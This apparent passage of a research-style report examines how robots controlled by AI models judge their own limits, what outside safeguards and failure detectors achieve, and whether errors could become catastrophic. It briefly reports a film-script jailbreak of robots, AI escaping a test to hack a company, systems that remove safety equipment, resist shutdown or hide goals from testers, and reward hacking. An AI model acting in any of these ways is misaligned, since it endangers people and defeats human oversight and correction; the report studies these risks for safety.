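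The link to robots is an inference, since Yax and colleagues tested only small language models on multiple-choice questions. A larger model that reasons at length or uses tools might find evidence against its first answer, and a robot can sometimes test an object by nudging it before lifting it. Consistency is also still useful in new conditions, as the correlation of 0.81 on unfamiliar medical topics shows. A robot that stopped whenever its plans conflicted would avoid some accidents, but not those where it was confident.

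### Could better self-knowledge make AI more dangerous?

One objection to this training is that it could make a harmful system more effective. Barkan and colleagues argue that a system that can predict its own failures is more useful to someone who misuses it, and more dangerous if it pursues harmful aims of its own. By avoiding the attempts most likely to fail, such a system would waste less effort and be less likely to alert people that something is wrong.

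Better self-knowledge could make a system's harmful plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose the plan needs five successful steps, and any failure would lead someone to stop it. If the system chooses steps with a 70% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about 17% of the time. If knowing its limits better lets it choose steps with a 95% chance, the plan succeeds about 77% of the time, even though the system is no more skilled at any given step.

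Barkan and colleagues think that overconfidence currently limits this kind of risk, but that calibration could improve quickly. They recommend continuing to measure calibration, including on tests of dangerous abilities. Overconfidence is an unreliable protection because an overconfident system still makes attempts, and some succeed. Leaving systems overconfident would also mean accepting preventable accidents in machines that nobody is misusing.

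For a machine with one physical job, the case for better self-knowledge is much stronger than the case against it. A warehouse arm that can predict when it is about to drop a box can stop in time, and this skill adds little to its ability to do harm. The results from Yax and colleagues suggest that what the machine learns about its accuracy would mostly apply to that job and similar ones, although its sense of its own consistency might carry over to different jobs.

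The balance is less clear for a general-purpose model that controls a robot and can also write software or plan a project, because knowing its own limits could help it with any of these. Developers can reduce the risk by training it to predict failures only in its physical tasks, and by sending the warnings to the people in charge as well as to the model. They would need to test separately whether the model refuses harmful tasks.

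## Can outside safeguards make up for poor self-monitoring?

Outside safeguards can prevent many of the injuries that poor self-monitoring would cause, especially those from collisions. They work less well when the job requires contact with people or dangerous objects, and when conditions differ from those in which engineers tested them.

### Limits that don't depend on the AI

Safety engineers rarely rely on a part to detect its own limits. A boiler has no way to detect that its steel is about to split, so engineers fit a valve that releases steam at a set pressure. They can treat an overconfident AI in the same way, by keeping it to conditions it can handle, checking it with separate equipment and giving it a safe way to fail. If they do this well, the AI can misjudge its limits without hurting anyone.

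Outside safeguards also protect against dangers unrelated to the AI's confidence. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which Barez and his colleagues got AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things by presenting the request as dialogue for a film script. Barez wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. Such a brake works whether the robot has misjudged a situation or someone has tricked it.

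The broadest limit is the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. A company might restrict a delivery robot to mapped pavements, in daylight and without snow. The robot then needs less self-monitoring, because it can detect snow much more easily than it can detect that it is about to make a mistake. But some boundaries are hard to detect. A temporary lane closure can put a car outside its domain, and the car has to recognise the closure to detect that it is outside.

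Independent sensors can catch errors that the main system misses. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and a separate radar-based brake misses 1 in 100 of those errors. If the two fail independently, an error gets past the brake about once in 100,000 hours. But if 5% of the errors happen in conditions that also disable the brake, the brake misses about 6% of all the errors, and one gets through about every 17,000 hours. A second sensor is therefore most useful if it works differently from the first, as radar does from a camera.

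Limits on speed and force reduce the harm from undetected errors. A moving arm's energy rises with the square of its speed, so an arm at a quarter of the speed hits with a sixteenth of the energy. Engineers can also make a robot stop whenever someone comes too close, and they can calculate that distance without relying on any estimate from the AI. Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake. The arm travels 0.25 metres before it stops, while a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres. The robot must therefore begin to respond when the person is at least 0.89 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error.

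Cutting the power is not always a safe way to stop. SAE's driving-automation standard uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 4 car must reach that state without relying on a person. The right state depends on the situation, as the Cruise accident showed.

Two standards for automated vehicles build on this way of thinking. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow even though the camera is working. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Developers then try to reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and to find the unknown ones. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a company's product is acceptably safe. It sets no maximum accident rate,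 but it calls for the company to keep checking after release whether the assumptions in its argument still hold.

The engineers' position is right about many machines. A factory robot behind a fence can greatly overestimate its abilities without endangering anyone outside the fence. But when a machine works among people, a safeguard often has to detect that a particular action is a mistake, which a fixed limit on speed or location cannot do.

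### Asking for help before acting

A robot can ask a person when it is unsure, and the operator can set how often it may be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early and influential method for this in robots that plan with a language model. The paper's example is a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

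The language model first writes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each. KnowNo compares these probabilities with a threshold rather than relying on them directly. It sets the threshold with a technique called conformal prediction, using past cases in which people marked the right action.

For each past case i, the method calculates a score κᵢ, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model gave the right action little chance. If there are N past cases and the operator accepts a failure rate of ε, the cut-off is:

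$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil\text{-th smallest of } \kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_N$$

The brackets mean rounding up. In a new case, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If it keeps exactly one, it carries out that action, and otherwise it asks for help.

Suppose that in nine past cases the model gave the right action probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 10%, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. If the operator accepts a failure rate of 20%, the cut-off is the eighth smallest score, since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.70, so an action needs a probability of at least 30% to pass. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both pass and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 90%, only that action passes and the robot goes ahead.

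If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the method is guaranteed to keep the right action among its options at least 80% of the time. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and the right action passes in eight of them. If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action, the robot also completes at least 80% of its tasks.

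This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of past cases, so an unlucky set could fall short of the target. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a slightly stricter cut-off, which gave them a 99% chance of reaching the target with their set. For tasks with several steps, they scored each past task by the lowest confidence assigned to any of its correct steps.

The researchers then tested KnowNo on physical robots. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

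| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Trials in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |
| Task completed if it never asked | 38% | 51% |

Asking for help greatly increased the robots' success, but they asked very often. In the kitchen, their plans met the target but task completion fell short, because the guarantee covers only the choice of action, not the robot's ability to carry it out.

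The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, whose probabilities favoured some answer letters over others, the robot's plans still met the target success rate, but it would have asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. The outside safeguard made up for poor self-monitoring here, but it needed more of a person's time.

To guarantee 99.9% success without asking every time, even the simplest version of the method needs at least 999 past cases. The guarantee also counts every failure equally, so the 15% of failures an operator accepts could include the metal bowl.

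More seriously, the guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the old ones. Suppose the robot from the nine-case example moves to a hospital, where the model gives a wrong action 90% probability in 30 of every 100 requests. In those 30, only the wrong action passes the 30% threshold, so the robot acts without asking. It therefore succeeds at most 70% of the time, although the operator asked for 80%. The threshold doesn't reveal the problem because it is still based on the nine cases from the old building. Consistent errors of the kind that Yax and colleagues found in unfamiliar topics would cause the same failure.

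Later methods try to keep the threshold up to date. One of them, ConformalDAgger, recalibrates from occasional expert labels, according to *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers have applied conformal prediction to the robot's movements, where KnowNo offered no protection.

### Detectors that watch the robot while it works

A failure detector monitors a robot during a task and raises an alarm if the task seems to be going wrong. Some detectors need only the robot's outputs. They might sample ten possible next movements from the model and measure how much these differ, or use a second model to assess progress from the camera images. Others read the model's internal activity.

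*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Its developers were concerned that VLAs succeed on 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones. They recorded successful and failed attempts at several tasks and trained a small network to predict failure from activity in the VLA's final layer. They then tested the network on tasks left out of its training. The table gives average AUROC in simulation.

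| What the detector uses | Tasks in its training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the robot's chosen tokens | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Differences among ten possible movements | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Similarity to stored successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The first row covers only two of the four model-simulator combinations, because the other models produce no tokens. Even so, reading the internal activity worked far better than trusting the robot's own probabilities, and most of the benefit carried over to new tasks. It also took less than a millisecond, while generating ten movements more than doubled one model's running time.

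An AUROC of 0.78 still means that about 22 of every 100 pairs of success and failure are ranked in the wrong order. The new tasks were also quite similar to the old ones, with the same robots and simulators. An alarm can also come too late to prevent breakage, even if it still saves time. In some physical trials, *SAFE* raised the alarm after the object had slipped out of the gripper.

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold here too, but the guarantee differs from KnowNo's. It limits how often the detector interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. It doesn't limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Like KnowNo's guarantee, it holds only if new attempts resemble the old ones.

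In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the detector for change. They ran the robot again with added clutter and reworded instructions, then used these attempts to train the detector and set its threshold. They tested the detector on a physical arm with new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The measure below, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that the detector catches, and a perfect score is 1.

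| | *SAFE* | *SAFECAST* | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 on a physical arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST on a physical arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The added variety helped with both VLAs, and in both cases the detector's scores also became significantly better at separating failures from successes. With π0, however, both detectors scored worse than a rule that calls every attempt a failure. That rule scores well because more than half the attempts failed, but it can't separate failures from successes, so it is useless in practice. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that detection may still get worse under changes they didn't include, and that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

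Jadhav and colleagues instead let the detector keep learning after release. They replayed 434 recorded attempts by four VLAs on physical robot arms, in which the task and the version of the VLA changed without warning. A fixed detector's AUROC fell from 0.62 on its original task to 0.54 after the change, little better than guessing. A detector that updated its last layer after each attempt reached 0.66, beating even one that started afresh when the change happened, which reached 0.61.

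Their alarm threshold also adjusts automatically, but only after successes, because an alarm is false only if the attempt succeeds. With a target of one false alarm per ten successes, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so nine such successes offset one false alarm. In simulation, this kept the false alarm rate close to the target except when two conditions changed together.

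A robot that completes 200 tasks a day would still raise about 20 false alarms at that target. The detector also learns from failures only after they happen, which is acceptable for dropped blocks but not where the first failure could injure someone. No robot in the replayed attempts stopped because of an alarm, so it is unclear how much damage the method would prevent.

### When the safeguard is a person

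Most of these methods end by calling a person, who may have very little time. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres a second, so an alert two seconds before a crash gives the driver about 60 metres to look up, understand the scene and brake. People supervising a reliable machine also get little practice. If a machine needs a person to intervene once in 10,000 hours, someone who watches it for 2,000 hours a year will see an emergency about once in five years.

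A good record can also lead people to trust a machine in conditions where they shouldn't. They may not realize this, because a mistake that does no damage can go unnoticed. Experiments on AI advice provide some evidence of how people cope with an unreliable system, although the ones described here did not test anyone supervising a machine.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that people's performance fell sharply when the AI they were using got worse, then partly recovered. In another of its tests, misleading advice reduced correct answers from 51% to 34% among non-experts doing an art task, and from 51% to 44% among professionals doing a dermatology task. Expertise may have limited the professionals' drop, but the two tasks are too different to be sure. Partial recovery is also less helpful when an AI acts in the physical world, because the harm may come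 during the initial fall.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with advice from an AI, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. If the same is true of people who supervise machines, good supervision depends partly on good self-monitoring by the machine and can't simply replace it.

A single figure for a machine's overall reliability would be less useful to a supervisor. It could correct their general opinion of the machine but, like System A's constant 80%, it couldn't help them identify which actions to stop.

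### Jobs that require contact

Researchers in physical AI safety argue that the methods that make cars and factory arms safe won't carry over to general-purpose robots. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab on the subject, point out that driverless-car safety centres on avoiding collisions, whereas most physical tasks require contact. They say existing standards mainly aim to prevent impacts above a critical force. Robots that have to touch things therefore usually work behind fences, which rules out most of what people would want from a robot at home.

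Many dangers in a home involve little force. A robot could hand a toddler a knife without exceeding any limit on speed or pressure. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He proposes zones that a robot's arms can't enter, which would prevent some of these accidents, but a robot has to enter such zones to help a patient out of bed.

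Alt and colleagues also doubt that anyone could list all the dangerous situations in a kitchen with a child in it. Even if someone could, a safeguard would have to detect the child before it could apply a rule about children. Detecting the child usually requires another AI system, so the safeguard is no longer independent in the way a pressure valve is.

One safeguard is to narrow the robot's job, for example by locking the knives away, forbidding it to carry hot liquids, or letting it work only when no children are at home. These rules would prevent injuries without requiring anyone to foresee every accident. But each makes the robot less useful, so a company selling a general household robot will be under pressure to relax them. The objection to relying on outside safeguards is therefore strong for a robot that does everything in the house, and much weaker for one that only vacuums.

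### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act also relies mostly on outside safeguards for high-risk systems. It requires makers to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. People must be able to oversee the systems, understand their limits and stop them safely. The Act doesn't require the systems to give calibrated confidence estimates.

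These duties start later than lawmakers first planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for rules on uses that the Act lists individually, such as AI safety components in electricity supply. It gives 2 August 2028 for rules on AI in regulated products.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took most machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Alt and colleagues' remark that the AI Act treats most advanced physical AI as high-risk therefore needs qualifying, because most duties for robots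 that count as machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation.

The aim was to spare manufacturers from following two overlapping sets of rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions, in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, that this leaves workers without equivalent protection in the meantime. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, with no record to help explain why.

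That objection is partly right, because the specific AI duties are missing for now, but general machinery law still applies. The Machinery Regulation, which set a start date of 20 January 2027, forbids machines with self-evolving behaviour from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. This is a legal version of the engineers' hard limit. Until the new requirements arrive, manufacturers can show compliance by following technical standards written for the AI Act. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published only one such standard, on quality management, after missing deadlines in April and August 2025.

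## Could this cause a catastrophe, or only accidents?

A machine that misjudges its limits is much more likely to cause local accidents than a catastrophe, because a catastrophe requires several other things to go wrong. A local accident is one that hospitals, emergency services and insurers can deal with, such as a car crash or a dropped patient. A catastrophe here means harm too great for a society to absorb. Some cases fall in between, such as a chemical leak that overwhelms one town but not a country.

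### What a catastrophe would require

An overconfident machine could contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. It could control something extremely dangerous, such as a power grid, a weapon or a laboratory that handles toxic chemicals. Or it could be one of many machines that make the same mistake at the same time. In both cases, the harm would also have to spread faster than people could stop it.

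A single machine might cause a catastrophe if its job is dangerous enough. Alt and colleagues give the example of an automated laboratory that accidentally makes and releases hazardous compounds. A household robot can't do that much damage alone, however badly it judges its own limits. Johnson and colleagues hope that self-monitoring could halt a bad plan before it causes a catastrophe, which matters most for machines with jobs as dangerous as the laboratory's.

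The speed of a shutdown matters because people can often limit the damage once they notice a problem. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down robots could mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. If 100 technicians each reached 10 robots a day, stopping 10,000 robots would take ten days. A remote command could stop them all in seconds, but a permanent network connection brings security and privacy risks. It could also deliver a faulty update to every robot at once.

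These conditions come from people's decisions about what a machine controls, how many copies to run and how quickly the copies can be stopped, not from the machine's overconfidence.

### Why the worst day can matter more than the average

If 10,000 robots each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day, and the failures are independent, about one robot fails per day on average. If all the failures have one shared trigger, no robots fail on most days, but all 10,000 fail together about once every 10,000 days.

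| | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of a year with no failures | Almost zero | 96% |
| Likely worst day in 27 years (10,000 days) | 6 or 7 failures | 10,000 failures, if the trigger occurs |

If one failure in ten put someone in hospital, the independent failures would produce one patient every ten days, while the shared trigger would produce 1,000 in a day. One city's hospitals might not cope with that, although a country's probably would. If the robots were vacuum cleaners that stopped when they failed, 10,000 failures would be only a nuisance.

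A good safety record is also much less reassuring if failures could share a trigger. A regulator would learn about independent failures within days. If the failures shared a trigger, the regulator would have only about a 4% chance of seeing any in the first year, and the first would also be the worst.

A shared fault makes many robots fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at about the same time. Waymo's closed-lane recall covered its whole fleet, but the cars entered closures a few at a time because each had to encounter one. A faulty update or a date that the software mishandles could affect a whole fleet at once. Operators can reduce the risk from updates by sending each one to 1% of the robots first. In a fleet of 10,000, a bad update would then disable 100 robots instead of all of them.

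Even a small shared risk can matter across many fleets. If only 1% of each robot's risk comes from a trigger shared by its whole fleet, that trigger occurs about once in 2,700 years. But with 1,000 such fleets, each with its own trigger, an entire fleet would fail about every 2.7 years.

### Consistent and erratic mistakes

Whether copies of a model fail together depends partly on whether the model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

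$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part, as when a model picks the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the erratic part, as when its answer changes from one attempt to the next. For a task that either succeeds or fails, with a chance of failure q, the formula becomes:

$$q = q^2 + q(1-q)$$

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the tasks:

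$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

An error-incoherence of 0 means all the error is consistent, and 1 means it is all erratic. For example, two robots might each do 100 kinds of task and fail 1% of the time overall. One always fails at the same task and never at the others, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a 1% chance of failing at each task, so its error-incoherence is 0.99. An owner can make the first robot safe by taking that one task away from it, but no such fix exists for the second.

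If 10,000 copies of the first robot all got the task it can't do on the same day, every copy would fail. With the second robot, only about 100 would fail. Erratic errors therefore give some protection against everything failing at once, but not if the shared situation is very difficult. If each robot had a 30% chance of failing in a snowstorm, a storm that hit all 10,000 would still cause about 3,000 failures.

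### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested three leading models from summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and open models from the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In most cases the researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

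The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors became. Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could have explained this pattern. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the same question or repair. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although success rates were similar. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and made most of them slightly less erratic, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between longer and shorter attempts.

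Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors were less erratic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as erratic as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error). In a separate survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, organisations and well-known people by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

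Averaging several answers reduced the erratic errors. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.4, averaging four answers cuts variance to 0.1 and the total error from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging more answers can't bring the total error below 0.1, because the bias remains.

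This is hard to do with physical actions, because a robot that drops a glass can't undo the damage and try again. If it has time, it can compare several plans before it moves, but that would not reveal an error that appears in all of them.

### The forecast of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through unpredictable mistakes, like those in industrial accidents, than by steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. In their summary of the paper for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such an accident could be catastrophic even though the AI had no harmful goal.

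The forecast does not apply when a model fails because developers rewarded the wrong behaviour. If they reward a warehouse robot only for speed, it may learn to throw fragile boxes, and further training on the same reward would make it better at throwing them. The researchers think their tests had little of this problem, but they worry that a badly chosen reward could become the main source of error as models improve. They therefore want more research on choosing the right training goals.

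Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, had made a similar forecast in a 2023 essay. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* raises the objection that high intelligence might make up for low coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an AI's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with ten times the ability and half the coherence would then still be five times as effective.

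### Do the experiments support the forecast?

Critics accept that errors became more erratic on longer tasks, but dispute what this implies. The forum user RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that a model can score close to 1 for incoherence while making hardly any errors, and so could be extremely effective at pursuing a goal. RobertM also argues that the paper overstates the effect of model size. In another model family, Gemma 3, errors became less erratic as models got larger on four of five groups of questions.

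In replies to RobertM, the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications, and they revised their blog post. They still maintained that the link with task length was extremely robust. They also argued that erratic errors would be safer than consistent ones, because copies of a model would be less likely to pursue the same unwanted goal.

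RobertM's objection matters for accidents too, because the share of failures that are erratic can rise while the number of erratic failures falls. Suppose one robot fails 100 times in a million tasks, and half its failures are erratic. A newer robot fails 10 times in the same number of tasks, and 90% of its failures are erratic. The newer robot has a higher share of erratic failures but only 9 of them, compared with 50 for the older one.

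*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts at the same question. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions themselves, whichever model answered them, and the experiments don't rule this out.

In *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a third critic proposes a way to find out what causes the erratic errors. The critic distinguishes models that lose track of an earlier warning, models that never check for a danger, and models that understand the danger but make the wrong choice. Repeating the warning just before the decision should help with the first problem, and giving the model a way to ask for more information should help with the second. The critic expects these two fixes to prevent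 most failures, but has not tested this. Poor self-monitoring fits the second problem best, because a model that doesn't recognise its own uncertainty has little reason to check.

The same critic points out that tests such as SWE-bench allow retries and rarely include an action that would be disastrous by itself. This is a serious gap in the forecast of industrial accidents. None of the tests involved a robot or measured harm, and an accident also depends on what the machine controls and whether anyone can stop it.

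Many known failures of physical and game-playing systems have also been consistent rather than erratic. KataGo repeatedly lost to the same ring-shaped trap, and Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after a recall for a similar fault. Nobody has published how often the cars handled such closures correctly, so we can't calculate their error-incoherence. But these cases suggest that future accidents could easily come from repeated mistakes, the kind most likely to affect many copies of a system at once.

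### Ordinary accidents that society can manage

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society can manage AI accidents as it manages those of other technologies. They expect AI to be transformative, as electricity was, but to spread slowly in dangerous work. Driverless cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand testing only as fast as safety allowed.

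Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation where market pressure isn't enough. They note that Waymo has done better commercially than Cruise and Uber's driverless-car unit, which both had worse safety practices. They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading.

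AI accidents have been compared to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but didn't race in the same way to build power stations. A country with unsafe power stations suffers much of the harm itself, and public opposition slowed the industry in many places.

This is a strong argument about machines that fail one at a time, because each accident gives people a chance to correct the fault before the next. It is weaker when a shared trigger could make many machines fail at once, since there might be no warning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar risk, that an AI controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and they recommend spreading control among more companies. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. Their case for ordinary management therefore doesn't cover some of the conditions most likely to turn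 an error into a catastrophe.

Kapoor and Narayanan changed some of their views after hundreds of OpenAI's software agents reached the internet during a test in summer 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also write that they had paid too little attention to how uneven AI abilities are, so they underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as hacking. But they think the incidents support their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still far from causing serious harm.

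Their preferred protection is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from unexpected failures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) argues that governments can build resilience without extraordinary powers, but notes that they have been reluctant to invest in it. For robots, resilience could include backup staff and power systems that people can run by hand.

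### Physical harm as a distinct large risk

Alt and colleagues think AI that acts in the physical world needs separate attention because its effects are often irreversible and could occur on a large scale. A death can't be undone the way deleted files can usually be restored from a backup. They also expect dependence on robots to be hard to reverse. If people redesign workplaces around robots and lose the skills to do the work themselves, switching off a faulty fleet could also cause harm.

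Poor self-monitoring is only a small part of their concern. They write that most of the risk from advanced physical AI is not immediate physical harm. They worry more about robots that remove their own safety equipment or build copies of themselves, and about owners of robot fleets gaining too much economic or political power. They also warn that terrorists could misuse civilian drones.

They identify ways harm could spread, but don't estimate how likely these are. Their argument is most convincing for machines that are both numerous and hard to stop, or that handle something very dangerous. A thousand slow robots with different software and working stop buttons pose much less risk of catastrophe, even if each one is overconfident.

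### Competent systems with the wrong goals

Other researchers think the greater danger is an AI that competently pursues a harmful goal. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI far more capable than people is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be wrong, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if it is built with anything like current methods.

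In an interview, the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development (Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models fairly well behaved but remains very worried about future ones (posting as evhub, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

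If anyone builds a capable system with a harmful goal, it could do far more damage than one that blunders, because it might try to prevent people from shutting it down. An overconfident robot that drops its load won't normally resist someone who cuts its power.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before better measurements resolved the question. Even on their view, the risk deserves research. But it needs different safeguards from an ordinary accident, because training a model to recognise its limits would not correct its goals.

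### What evidence would help decide?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we should expect dangerous faults to appear first in small incidents and companies to correct them before they cause widespread harm. Waymo's closed-lane failures are mixed evidence for this. California and the company acted before any reported injury, but the first recall did not end the problem. The evidence would be more convincing if a long series of faults stopped recurring after repair, including faults in machines that control something much more dangerous than a car.

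Alt and colleagues' concern would become more convincing if one fault affected many machines in different places at once, or if an operator needed days to stop a fleet. To investigate this before a disaster, operators could run drills to measure how quickly they can stop every robot safely, and regulators could record how many machines depend on the same model and what those machines control.

The most important evidence of a risk from competent systems with the wrong goals would be a model that pursued the same unintended goal across many attempts and situations, especially if it hid that goal from its developers. Repeating Hägele and colleagues' experiments on newer models would help show whether errors on long tasks remain erratic. However, a model that was good at hiding a goal might make no revealing errors during a test, so a reassuring result would be limited evidence.

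A few years without a disaster would do little to settle the disagreement. Even if the 10,000 robots in the earlier example all shared one dangerous fault, they would have a 69% chance of going ten years without a failure.
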